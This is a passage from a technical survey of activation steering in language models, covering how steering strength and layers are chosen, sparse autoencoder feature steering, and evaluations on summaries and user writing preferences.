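Xie steered two Gemma 2 models toward step-by-step solutions of mathematics problems. At a high constant strength, the smaller model wrote "Since Since Since". With the decaying strength, it solved 19% of a set of school problems, up from 6% without steering. But adding "Since" to the prompt gave 18%, and adding eight worked examples gave 27%. An answer counted as right if the correct number appeared anywhere in it. The decay also needed tuning. On the larger model, k = 1 and k = 2 did worse than higher values, and the best value was 3 on one set of problems and 4 on another.

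### Measuring how much steering is still needed

A fixed schedule fades at the same rate for every prompt, even if one answer switches to Italian at the first word and another takes ten. Dynamic Activation Composition, the method that Scalena and colleagues propose, sets the strength afresh at each token. It compares the model's next-token distribution without steering, P, with the distribution under a strong trial push of α = 2, P₂, and uses the KL divergence between them as the strength:

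α_t = the smaller of KL(P ‖ P₂) and 2

Suppose that, at the start of an answer, the unsteered model gives "Two" a probability of 0.9 and "Due" 0.1, and the trial push reverses these figures. The divergence is about 1.76, so the method steers at 1.76. A few Italian words later, the unsteered model might give the next Italian word 0.9 and the trial push might raise this to 0.95. The divergence is then about 0.02, and steering all but stops. (The KL cap in *Neural Procedural Memory* uses the same measure in the opposite way, since there a large divergence rules a strength out.)

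The experiments combined each of several languages with unsafe or informal answers. In most cases, the dynamic rule gave the best balance of control and fluency. The strength usually dropped sharply after the first few tokens, which suggests that even the linear schedule steers too much in the middle of an answer.

The method compares only the most probable tokens, and the operator must still choose how much of the total probability they cover. A share of 0.5 worked best overall, while at 0.95 one answer that should have been in French came out in English. The choice of 2 as the trial strength also matters, because a small divergence can mean either that the answer already shows the intended behavior or that the trial steering was too weak to change it. There is also no clear reason to set the strength to exactly 1 when the divergence is 1. The extra runs of the model at each token add computation,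 and all the tests used a single model.

ACT, from Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Activation Steering*, takes its measurement from inside the model. A classifier reads the output of an attention head and gives a score p between 0 and 1 for how truthful it looks. The strength is

α(1 − p + β)

With α = 12 and β = 0, a score of 0.2 gives a strength of 9.6 and a score of 0.9 gives 1.2. Like a content-based gate, this rule can raise the strength again if the answer goes wrong later.

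ACT also sorts the training questions into groups and builds a separate vector for each, which accounts for most of its benefit. On questions that invite common misconceptions, the original LLaMA-7B scored 23.1% on a measure that combines truth and informativeness. A single vector raised the score to 27.6% at constant strength and 29.7% at adaptive strength. Several vectors raised it to 40.4% and 42.3% respectively, so adaptive strength added about two points in either case. The automatic judge rated 58% of the full method's answers truthful, while human readers judged only 48% truthful. An operator has to choose α, β, the number of groups and the number of attention heads to steer.

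### Steering only the first positions

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, compare steering with prompting, where an instruction adds tokens only at the beginning but can shape the whole answer. They prove that, under certain conditions, steering at one existing token can produce exactly the same output from a single attention head as adding a prompt token, with the rest of the context held fixed. The proof does not extend to a whole model generating text freely, so they tested the idea on model behaviour.

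Prefix Steering steers the first k positions at a constant strength and leaves later positions unsteered. The count starts at the final token of the prompt, so setting k = 1 changes only that token's activation and does not steer any of the answer directly.

They tested four models, Qwen3 with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 3 with 7 and 32 billion, on five tasks:

- refusing harmful requests
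- writing with positive sentiment
- writing politely
- ending a mathematics solution with the answer in a box
- ending a mathematics solution with the answer in plain text

A language model judged whether each response showed the target behaviour. For the first three tasks, the researchers measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. For the last two, they measured how many mathematics problems the model solved.

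The Prefix Steering experiments used difference-of-means vectors and tried strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the average activation norm at nine depths in each model. Among the combinations that retained at least 80% of the unsteered model's ability on 50 tuning examples, they kept the one with the most control. Prefix Steering therefore still requires the usual sweep, here 36 combinations of layer and strength, and the operator must also choose k.

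Steering one or five positions often kept much of the control of full steering, which steers every token, and preserved more of the model's ability. In a closer study of refusals on OLMo 3 7B, steering longer spans added a little control but reduced ability more. Raising the strength partly made up for steering only a short prefix, but under full steering it made the model only slightly safer and substantially reduced its ability. COAST, the weighted rotation method, showed the same general pattern.

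Full steering did give stronger control in some cases. The choice of strengths may also have hurt its results, because each value is ten times the one before. Its best strength could lie between 0.1 and 1, but the researchers tested no values in between. A finer grid might reduce the advantage of short prefixes.

On OLMo 3 7B, Zhu and Zhu also compared Prefix Steering with linear decay, exponential decay, Dynamic Activation Composition and ACT's strength rule. Several of these gave more control on some tasks, but none consistently improved both control and ability. Steering at five positions generally gave more control than steering at one, but reduced ability somewhat.

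The adaptive rules could probably have performed better in this test. Zhu and Zhu kept constants from the original papers, which had used other models and steered attention heads. They also used ACT's rule with a single vector, although most of ACT's gains had come from using multiple vectors. The exponential schedule keeps 68% of its strength after 50 tokens, so its results are little evidence about faster decay.

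Prompting worked well for sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering gave stronger control over refusals and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models already tend to put mathematical answers in boxes, so an instruction to use a box matches their usual behavior, while an instruction to use plain text goes against it. If that is right, brief steering is most useful for instructions that the model tends not to follow.

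### How a short push can last

In one example, steering only the final prompt token made the model begin with "Sorry" and then refuse, but the opening word itself could have led to the rest of the refusal. The answer-format tasks are stronger evidence that steering has a lasting effect, because the model shows the target behaviour only at the end, after writing out its reasoning.

Zhu and Zhu suggest that the push may change a lasting internal state, or it may change the early words, which then guide the later ones. Their experiments don't separate these explanations. The cache could easily preserve a changed internal state, since the altered keys and values of the final prompt token remain available to every later token, much as in the method of Belitsky and colleagues. A further experiment could give the steered opening to an unsteered model as plain text. If the later behaviour disappeared,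 the early words alone would not be enough to explain it.

Scalena and colleagues had found that steering only the first step almost never changed the language of an answer. Their study used a different model and different vectors, but the task may matter too. A refusal is hard to abandon once it has begun, while "Due" can start a sentence in either language. Steering only a short prefix is therefore most likely to work when the first words commit the model to the behaviour. Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that longer answers and tasks that need control at several stages may require continued steering.

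### Trading positions for strength

Zhu and Zhu also derive how much stronger a push at one position must be to replace weaker pushes at several. Let a_i be the attention weight on position i before steering, λ the strength at each of the several positions, and j the one position to steer instead. The matching strength is

β* = λ · (sum of a_i over the steered positions) / a_j

If the model attends equally to ten positions, a push of 0.1 at all of them corresponds to a push of 1.0 at one. If position j gets twice as much attention as each of the other nine, the same push of 0.1 at all ten corresponds to a push of 0.55 at j alone.

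The rule follows from the weighted average that a head computes. Each push contributes in proportion to its attention weight, so ten equal pushes contribute the same total as one push ten times as strong. The match would be exact if steering left the attention weights unchanged, but a push also alters keys, which shifts the weights. A test on 100 harmful requests compared one steered position with 128 positions steered at 0.1. Of the strengths tried at the single position, β* reproduced the attention output most closely on average.

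The formula matches the output of an attention head, not the model's behaviour. Heads distribute their attention differently, so no single β* suits all of them, and repeated pushes change later activations, which the calculation treats as fixed. A perfect match would also be undesirable, because it could reproduce the harm of full steering along with its control over the model. Zhu and Zhu therefore chose their strengths by testing rather than with the formula.

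### Using feedback to set the strength

Engineers often control a changing system with feedback: they measure what it does, subtract this from the target, and let the error set the next correction. Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, apply this to OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements of a robot arm. They steer the height or speed of the arm by setting the activations of ten neurons to α. At each step, a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller computes

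α_t = K_P e_t + K_I (sum of all errors so far) + K_D (e_t − e_{t−1})

where e_t is the target minus the measured height or speed. The first term responds to the current error, the second to an error that persists, and the third to how fast the error is changing. The researchers set the three gains to 4, 0.5 and 1. If the first two errors were 0.5 and 0.3, the second strength would be 1.2 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 1.4.

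Over four groups of simulated tasks, the unsteered robot succeeded 71% of the time. Steering with a fixed α of 20 lowered this to 27% for height and about 2% for speed. With the PID controller, the success rates were 71% and 72.5% respectively, but the robot's behaviour hardly changed. Its average speed was 14.3 centimetres per second, compared with 14.2 without steering and a target of 30, and its average height also stayed almost the same. On these tasks, the controller seems to have kept the success rate up mainly by steering very little.

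On a second benchmark, the controller raised the average speed from 16.9 to 18.9, and a controller trained by reinforcement learning raised it to 21.4. The success rate also rose, from 40% to 46% with the first controller and 49% with the trained one. The trained controller was also rewarded for completing the task, so its higher success rate may not come from better control of speed.

A robot's height and speed can be measured directly, but politeness and truthfulness have no such sensor. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, use the activation's coordinate along the steering direction, measured in standard deviations from its usual value. Their controller, CLABS, keeps the strength fixed and uses the error to set the probability of steering each token:

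probability = p₀ + κ_P e_t + κ_I ē_t, limited to between 0 and 1

Here ē_t is a running average of recent errors. With p₀ = 0.2, κ_P = 0.1 and κ_I = 0.2, a token with an error of 1 has a 34% chance of being steered if the running average is 0.2, and a 50% chance if the average is also 1. A lasting drift therefore leads to more steering than a brief dip. The operator sets the target coordinate, the gains, the length of the memory, the strength, and the share of tokens to steer. Calibration then derives p₀ from that share.

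Eshraghi and colleagues tested two models on three behaviours, comparing methods that steered the same share of tokens. CLABS and a simpler gate without memory changed the behaviour most, and CLABS had its clearest advantage when only a few tokens could be steered. The team also proves that the controller settles for suitable gains, assuming that the coordinate responds linearly to steering. Even then, a gap from the target can remain, because the running average gives old errors less and less weight.

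*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and Nguyen, 2025) steers language models with a PID controller that accumulates errors across layers instead of across tokens. *Noise Out, Bias In* (2026) applies feedback to diffusion language models, which refine a text over several passes, and argues that there may be no constant strength that suits every example.

The coordinate in CLABS is an internal proxy for the behaviour, so it could reach its target without the text improving, as in *ContextEcho*. A judge could instead score the text after each sentence. This measurement would be closer to the robot's, but it would add a judge call per sentence, and steering could correct a lapse only after the model had written it.

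## Steering through sparse autoencoder features

Most of the methods so far build a steering vector from examples of the behaviour. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) provides ready-made directions instead. This network rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and many of these directions match concepts that people recognise, such as weddings or programming errors. Each direction's recorded activity on ordinary text looks like a natural unit for steering strength. Researchers have improved SAE steering by finding better directions to add and better features to target, but they still mostly find the strength by trial and error.

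### Encoding, decoding and two kinds of edit

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list of numbers z, nearly all of them zero. The decoder turns z back into an approximation of the activation, ĥ:

z = σ(hW_enc + b_enc)  and  ĥ = zW_dec + b_dec

The matrices W and offsets b are learned, and σ sets low values to zero. One SAE for Gemma-2-2B has 16,384 features for an activation of 2,304 coordinates. Each number in z is the activation level of one feature f, and the matching row of W_dec, written d_f, is that feature's direction. Training balances accuracy against sparsity. A common objective, given in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² plus β times the sum of the activation levels.

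SAE training doesn't specify which concepts to learn, so researchers label the features afterwards, usually by showing a language model the passages that most activate a feature and asking what they have in common. Neuronpedia, a public website, hosts such labels for many open models.

An operator can steer with a feature in two ways. The first is to add its direction, h ← h + αd_f, as with any other vector. The second, clamping, encodes the activation, sets the feature's level to a chosen value c and decodes the result. It then adds back the original reconstruction error, h − ĥ, so that the SAE's inaccuracies don't disturb the model. Because the decoder is linear, everything except the edited feature cancels:

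h ← h + (c − z_f) d_f

With c = 10, clamping pushes a token by 10 if the feature is inactive and by 2 if its level is already 8, while adding 10 pushes both tokens by 10. Any one feature is inactive on most text, so clamping and adding differ mainly after the concept has appeared. Clamping resembles setting a coordinate, except that it uses the encoder's output z_f instead of the activation's projection onto the direction.

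### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE steering with its main alternatives. It used 500 feature labels from each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B, as concepts to steer toward. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection for these models. For the methods that learn from examples, each concept had 72 responses containing it, written by a small OpenAI model, and 72 ordinary responses without it.

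The steered models then answered ten everyday instructions per concept at 14 strengths. A judge scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria, which were including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. For each concept, five instructions were used to choose the strength and the other five to test it.

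| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.70 | 0.73 | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Difference of means | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| SAE feature | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

ReFT-r1, the team's own method, trains one direction per concept both to detect the concept and to make the example responses more probable. It roughly matched LoRA at the earlier layer of each model but did clearly worse at the later one.

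The SAE average of 0.165 means that at least five answers in six scored zero, since the lowest possible score above zero is 1. Difference-of-means vectors also did badly, and at the later layer of each model they were only slightly better than SAE features. Simple steering methods in general therefore share much of the gap to prompting.

Wu and colleagues partly blame the labels, which often describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts. So they also used the training examples to pick the feature that best separated responses with the concept from those without it. This raised the chance that the feature ranked a response with the concept above one without it from 70% to 92%. But the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157, so a feature that recognises a concept well does not necessarily make the model express it.

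Tuning may also explain some of the low scores, because five answers, most of them scoring zero, are weak evidence for choosing among 14 strengths. The other steering methods had the same handicap, but prompting and fine-tuning did not, because they had no strength to choose.

### A better direction

*Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024) shows that the text that activates a feature can differ from the text that steering with it produces. One feature in Gemma-2-2B is active on the name of a month that follows a day, as in "1st of January". Adding its direction made the model write the digits of years, which often come next in such dates. Another feature is active on the word "say", but steering with it led to more text containing "hello".

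Their method, SAE-targeted steering, uses the SAE to measure what a vector does and then finds a vector with the desired effect:

1. Add a vector at layer 12 and let the model write short continuations of a prompt.
2. Run the finished text back through the model up to the same layer, average the activation level of every SAE feature, and subtract the averages for unsteered text. The result, y, lists the vector's effect on all 16,384 features.
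3. Repeat this for 50,000 vectors, using the feature directions of a larger SAE, and fit a linear formula that predicts the effect of any vector x: ŷ = xM + b.
4. To steer toward feature j, compute s = M_j/‖M_j‖ − Mb/‖Mb‖ and scale it to length 1.

The column M_j describes how much each coordinate of a vector raises feature j. If M_j were (3, 4), the vector of length 1 that raises the feature most would be (0.6, 0.8), which raises it by 5. The offset b captures changes that steering tends to cause regardless of the vector, and the second term in the formula counteracts them.

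This formula doesn't explicitly limit the effect on other features, but it scored 0.36 on average. The more obvious approach, using the pseudoinverse of M to solve for a vector that raises feature j and leaves the rest alone, scored only 0.12. Chalnev and colleagues attribute the difference to how they chose the strengths in the training data. They set α separately for each vector so that the model's cross-entropy rose by 0.5, which multiplies perplexity by about 1.65. A vector that disturbs many features reaches this increase at a low α, so its measured effect on any one feature is small, and the fitted formula gives it less weight.

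Choosing the strength that raises cross-entropy by a fixed amount is also an automatic rule, similar to the quality limit that Taimeskhanov and colleagues propose. But Chalnev and colleagues used it only to prepare the training data. In their tests, they tried a range of strengths and reported the best result for each method.

The tests covered nine targets, including weddings, anger, London and the French language. The steered model wrote 256 continuations of "I think", each 32 tokens long, and a judge rated them for behaviour and coherence. The table gives the product of the two ratings, each scaled between 0 and 1, averaged over the targets.

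| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| SAE feature direction | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| SAE-targeted steering | 0.36 | 0.34 |

Each method was compared at its best strength, so the improvement comes from the steering direction. On the smaller model, part of the improvement comes from the London target, where the new method scored 0.54 and the others scored less than 0.05. Without London, its lead over contrastive activation addition shrinks from 0.14 to 0.10. On the larger model, contrastive activation addition did better than the new method on four targets and about equally well on a fifth. Both were base models, without the training that turns a model into a chatbot, and the continuations were 32 tokens long, which leaves little time for problems to build up.

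SAE-targeted steering at low strength even raised the coherence rating on some targets, from 0.64 to about 0.71. The term that subtracts Mb seems to be the cause, since steering with that term alone produced a similar rise. Steering with it alone also filled the text with proper nouns, and Chalnev and colleagues suspect that these may have raised the judge's ratings.

The method requires a great deal of generated text for each model and layer, but afterwards an operator can compute a vector for any feature in the SAE. The target must exist as a feature. Gemma-2-9B's SAE had no feature for London alone, so the researchers combined features for large cities, cities in general and the United Kingdom. Soo and colleagues built on this method in 2025 with feature-guided activation additions, which compare SAE activations on contrasting examples to choose a set of target features, then look for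 a vector that produces their combined effect.

### A better feature

Another fix is to choose a different feature and still steer along that feature's own direction. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) choose features by their effect on the model's output rather than by the inputs that activate them. This would rule out the month feature for an operator who wants the model to write about months.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) use this output score as one filter in a larger procedure. They replace the automatic labels with tags that people gave to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to physics. For each feature, they compute the share of a post's tokens on which the feature is active and predict a tag when this share passes a threshold. They compare the predictions with the real tags, discard tags that have too few posts, discard features that have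 a low output score, and keep the 50 best feature-tag pairs.

They then clamped each feature in Gemma-2-9B at 20 values between 100 and 575. On several forums, the score was about equal to LoRA's in AxBench and far above the SAE scores there, but below prompting. In one successful example, which used a feature they had labelled "alcohol", the model correctly answered how to say "good evening" in French and then advised the user to drink responsibly, which scored 1.5. With a "China" feature, the model described Beijing when asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, and scored 0.

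The comparison with AxBench makes the new procedure look better than it should, because tags such as "baseball" are simpler than many of AxBench's labels. Prompting also improved with the simpler tags. A more informative check used the original Neuronpedia labels for all features and compared features the procedure had selected with randomly chosen ones. The selected features steered better, even without the output score, so selection itself helps.

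This seems to conflict with AxBench, where choosing features by how well they detected a concept brought no improvement. One difference is that Wu and colleagues had to find a feature for every concept, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches and could drop any concept that the SAE represented poorly. An operator who needs one particular behaviour cannot drop it and must work with whatever features the SAE has for it.

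The output score itself added only a modest improvement. Matching features to tags had probably already removed many unsuitable features, so the score may help more when it is the only filter.

Strength is a less likely explanation for the improvement over AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench used one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues report choosing it separately for each concept. Jørgensen and Hansen did base each choice on more answers, 15 compared with 5.

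CorrSteer (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2026) selects features whose activation correlates with success on a task, such as giving the right answer, without needing labels or a target concept. It sets each feature's strength to its mean activation on successful samples. This removes the sweep over strengths and keeps the steering within the feature's usual range, which may be enough to make a model slightly more accurate but not to make it change the subject.

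### A narrow range of strengths

The best-known case of SAE steering forced such a change of subject. In May 2024, Anthropic released a demonstration in which its model Claude 3 Sonnet kept returning to the Golden Gate Bridge because researchers had clamped one feature at a high value. A later attempt to reproduce the effect in Llama-3.1-8B, with the Eiffel Tower as the subject, shows how narrow the range of workable strengths can be.

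The clearest Eiffel Tower feature at layer 15 had a maximum activation of 4.77 on the text used to train the SAE. Adding its direction at a strength of 8 made the model answer "Who are you?" as if it were a large metal structure, and at 11 the answer became repetitive nonsense. When asked for business ideas, the model showed no obvious effect at 8 and mentioned the tower at 11, so no single strength in that range suited both prompts.

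Across 50 prompts, the best strength was about half the length of a typical activation at that layer, or roughly twice the feature's maximum activation. Slightly lower strengths had little effect, and higher ones soon ruined the text. Even the best strength scored only 0.44 on AxBench's scale, compared with 1.67 for an instruction in the prompt.

Lowering the sampling temperature, which makes word choice less random, and penalizing repeated tokens made the steered text more fluent without reducing mentions of the Eiffel Tower. Some of the damage from oversteering can therefore be repaired without changing the steering strength. Steering eight Eiffel Tower features across four layers, with their strengths tuned together, was only marginally better than steering one.

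Clamping the feature produced more references to the tower than adding its direction at the same value, with no loss of fluency. Wu and colleagues had found the reverse, with average scores of 0.088 for clamping and 0.165 for adding. A large difference either way is surprising, because the two edits are identical on tokens where the feature is inactive, and clamping adds less of the direction on other tokens.

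The formula in AxBench suggests a possible explanation. As printed, it leaves out σ, the step that sets low readings to zero, so an inactive feature can have a negative z_f. If the code works the same way, clamping gives an extra push to every token on which the feature is inactive, even when c is small. This would fit Wu and colleagues' odd finding that low clamping values changed the text in much the same way as high ones. The Eiffel Tower result comes from one feature and noisy scores, so neither experiment settles which edit is better.

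### Is there a natural scale?

A feature's usual activation is not a reliable unit for setting steering strength. Wu and colleagues expressed their strengths as multiples of the maximum activation. In the clamping experiment, they tested multiples from 0.4 to 100 and concluded that the best one varies by concept. Anthropic reported using 5 to 10 times the maximum in its model. In the Llama experiment, those multiples would have meant strengths of about 25 to 50, but anything above 20 almost always produced gibberish.

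Absolute strength values transfer even less well. Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama-3.1-8B effectively with Llama Scope, a public set of SAEs for that model. Their paper lists only strengths of 100 and above, while a typical activation at layer 15 of Llama has a length of about 15. If they used that range on it, they may have oversteered the model at every setting.

*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) offers a more direct test because its vectors have a built-in unit. It tries to control the language in which Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B write. For each of 21 languages, it averages the SAE activations over text in that language and subtracts the average for the other languages. It then adds α times this difference to z, decodes the result and restores the reconstruction error.

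Because the decoder is linear, α = 1 moves an activation by the full gap the SAE reconstructs between the target language and the rest. The SAE made the vector's contents easier to inspect but did not determine the steering strength, which the researchers chose in preliminary experiments. They used α = 5 for Llama and α = 100 for Gemma, and kept these values fixed for every language, layer and test example. Larger activations in Gemma can't by themselves explain the factor of 20, because the gap between languages would grow with them.

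### Choosing a layer by how the languages line up

The same study has a rule for choosing the layer without running the model with steering. The rule is based on the idea that steering needs a layer where languages share enough structure to keep the text fluent but are distinct enough to separate.

At each layer, the researchers compute a difference-of-means vector for each language against the others, then the correlation between each pair of vectors. They then calculate f, the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix divided by the sum of all its eigenvalues, which is the share of the variation along a single axis. They call f "multilinguality" and 1 − f "separability", and steer at the layers where the two are equal, which is where f crosses 0.5.

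The rule selected layers 14 and 23 in Gemma and layers 13 to 15 in Llama. The researchers then gave each model an English sentence to translate, wrote the instruction in one language and steered the output toward another. The table shows results with their multilingual SAEs, and asterisks mark the layers the rule selected. COMET is an automatic measure of translation quality.

| Model and layer | Output in the intended language (%) | COMET |
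|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 6 | 0.0 | 4.1 |
| Gemma, 14* | 54.4 | 73.6 |
| Gemma, 23* | 24.3 | 58.2 |
| Gemma, 32 | 17.1 | 47.4 |
| Gemma, 40 | 0.0 | 9.3 |
| Llama, 6 | 54.2 | 39.8 |
| Llama, 13* | 58.2 | 66.3 |
| Llama, 15* | 57.0 | 73.3 |
| Llama, 19 | 24.1 | 68.7 |
| Llama, 25 | 0.1 | 11.3 |

The selected layers gave the best balance in both models, though layer 23 in Gemma was much weaker than layer 14. With the public Gemma Scope SAEs, layer 32, which the rule had not selected, beat layer 23 on both measures. The comparison covers only five layers per model and uses one fixed strength, which may have suited some layers better than others.

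The explanation for the rule is also doubtful. Each vector compares one language with all the others, so with suitable weights the vectors always sum to zero, and they cannot all point the same way. A high f means the languages lie along one line, with some on each side. That could reflect a split between two groups of languages as easily as a structure they all share. The researchers acknowledge that 0.5 is a working definition and may not be the best threshold.

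Training the SAEs on many languages mattered less than the study's title suggests. At layer 14 in Gemma, SAEs the team trained the same way on English text alone reached 52.2% and a COMET of 73.2, almost the same as the multilingual ones. The public Gemma Scope SAEs reached 45.0% and 61.8, so most of the improvement over them must come from something else, such as how the team trained its own SAEs or how well the fixed strength suited those SAEs.

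### Changing the strength after training

A system could also choose a new feature at every token. *Control Reinforcement Learning* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2026) trains a small network, the policy, to do this with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the final answer is good. The policy takes the activation at one layer as input, picks one of about 16,000 features and adds that feature's direction with a fixed strength. The strength is an average of activation magnitudes over training samples that the model answered correctly, so nobody has to tune it by hand.

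On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the policy raised Gemma-2-2B's accuracy from 54.6% to 55.65%. Improvements were larger on some other tasks, but the features were not always the reason. On MMLU, accuracy rose by 3.3 points, but the policy added only 0.36 points beyond the gain from forcing the model to answer with a valid letter. On HarmBench, which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, the policy reached 49.1%, while always amplifying the most active feature reached 48.0%.

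The researchers then replaced the fixed strength with three rules that reset it at each token. One scaled it by the norm of the activation, another by feature activation, and the third used a second network's estimate of how well the answer is going.

| Strength | GSM8K | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 55.65 | 49.75 |
| Scaled by activation norm | 41.39 | 45.00 |
| Scaled by feature activation | 40.33 | 41.79 |
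| Set by the second network's estimate | 41.47 | 43.93 |

Cho and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch between training and use. The policy learned which features to pick while each was applied at the fixed strength. A feature that helps at that strength may do nothing at half of it and disrupt the calculation at double. The result is therefore evidence against changing the strength after training, but only weak evidence about per-token strengths in general. CLAS, which learns its strengths from example answers, did better than a constant strength in most tests.

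The size of the drop on GSM8K is also uncertain. In a separate experiment in the same paper, the policy trained on MMLU scored 31.0% on GSM8K, which the researchers report as 10.3 points below the unsteered model. The unsteered model would then have scored 41.3%, but its accuracy in the main results is 54.6%. If the per-token rules were tested under the conditions that gave 41.3%, they did about as well as no steering. A fairer test would train the policy from the start with a strength that varies by token, and compare it with a fixed-strength policy under the same conditions.

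## Tests on long answers, side effects and user preferences

Most of the evidence on choosing layers and strengths comes from researchers testing their own selection method. In several studies from 2026, researchers instead tuned ordinary steering fairly carefully, or tried it at many strengths, and looked for what still went wrong in emails, summaries and other long answers. A better search for the layer and strength could fix some of these failures, but it helps little when the steering vector doesn't capture the behaviour or captures something else as well.

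### Thirty-six writing preferences

*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* uses traits from PLUME, a benchmark in which users want emails and summaries in particular styles, such as rhyme or archaic language. The team built a difference-of-means vector for each of 36 traits in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and tuned each one at layers 16 and 20 with their two-stage search, which requires an average coherence of at least 75 out of 100.

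The team first tested the vectors on the kind of short question they had used for tuning, with the same judge. Even then, some vectors barely produced their trait or made the text incoherent. Incoherent text was more common with Qwen, and missing traits were more common with Llama. Bullet points, step-by-step structure and a formal tone worked well in both models, while rhyme, screenplay format and third-person narration were among the worst in both. The team suggests that the successful traits resemble the way chat models already write and affect the whole text, whereas rhyme matters mostly at the ends of lines. Steering with constant strength at every token suits such a local trait badly. A per-token gate might do better, but the team didn't test one.

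They then used the tuned vectors unchanged for emails and summaries. Many traits became weaker, more often in summaries than in emails. Second-person narration and headers transferred badly in both models, while tweet style, one of the weakest traits on the short questions, became much stronger. A different judge with a different scale scored these tasks, which may account for part of the gap, but a stricter judge alone would not explain why tweet style improved.

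### Several preferences at once

PLUME's users have about four preferences each, so the team also combined vectors. The table shows the results for two vectors at a time on the short questions. The loss is how many points, out of 100, the trait score fell compared with steering toward each trait alone, which scored about 76 in Qwen and 72 in Llama.

| Way of combining two vectors | Qwen, loss | Qwen, coherence | Llama, loss | Llama, coherence |
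|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, after removing their overlap | 28.5 | 36.8 | 15.7 | 56.0 |
| Each at its own layer | 26.6 | 40.5 | 18.9 | 47.7 |
| Average of the tuned vectors | 29.9 | 47.9 | 19.9 | 65.0 |
| Average of unit-length vectors, layer 16 | 40.1 | 97.0 | 25.7 | 94.5 |
| Average of unit-length vectors, layer 20 | 20.1 | 75.9 | 22.7 | 87.6 |

Strengths tuned for one vector at a time gave largely incoherent text when the team applied two vectors together. The unit-length methods kept the text coherent, but probably in part because they steer more gently. These methods set α to twice the average length of the vectors at that layer, so each of two vectors gets a push of about one average length. This equals a strength of roughly 1, near the bottom of the range that the team searched for single vectors. With four vectors, each gets half as much. This fits the results on emails and summaries,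 where adding traits made the text from the unit-length methods more coherent but made the traits weaker under every method. With four traits, the traits hardly appeared under most methods. The team notes that α may need retuning whenever the number of traits changes.

The only baseline in these comparisons is the same vector used alone. The team didn't try putting the preferences in the prompt, so the results show that steering falls short, but they don't show that an instruction would do better.

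### Summaries at increasing strength

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, did compare the two. They steered summaries of chats, news articles and scientific papers toward a topic, a sentiment, simpler or more complex language, or toxicity. The 13 models they tested had 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They chose middle-to-late layers by convention, without a search, and tried strengths from −5 to 5.

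As a check on the automatic measures, a language model rated 250 summaries at each strength on a scale from 0 to 1. The ratings appear to come from steering for readability, with positive strengths pushing toward simpler language.

| Strength | Simplicity | Faithfulness to the source | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| −1 | 0.17 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| −0.5 | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
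| 0 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.45 |

Steering toward simpler language had its full effect at a strength of 0.5, and higher strengths only did damage. Steering toward complex language achieved most of its change at a strength of −1, with little damage.

As steering strength increased, the model first invented facts that suited the target and then repeated words associated with it. In one example, the unsteered summary from a small Llama model reported that people had criticised the airline Finnair over its statements about flying in Ukrainian airspace. At a strength of 1.5 toward positive sentiment, the summary reported praise for the airline's efforts to reassure passengers. Such a sentence is fluent and could pass a coherence floor like the one in the preference study, so detecting the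 error requires comparing the summary with the source.

Steering sentiment produced invented facts more often than steering readability did. Larger models tolerated stronger steering. Steering toward toxicity had little effect until it was strong enough to degrade the text, probably because safety training had suppressed toxic behaviour.

### Steering compared with an instruction

Braun and colleagues conclude that steering controls small models more strongly than prompting, while the two are about equal in larger models. The advantage in small models depends on the steering strength. On a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, summaries from the 1-billion-parameter Llama model averaged −0.08 with a neutral prompt and no steering. Asking for a positive emphasis raised the average to 0.27, while steering raised it to 0.20 at a strength of 1 and 0.79 at a strength of 2. High steering strengths reduced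 text quality, but prompting hardly affected it.

Combining steering with a matching instruction gave the best balance. In Gemma 3 12B, steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5 to move the average sentiment to around 0.5, while a strength of 0.5 was enough with the instruction. The combination still damaged the text at high strengths, in some cases more than steering alone did.

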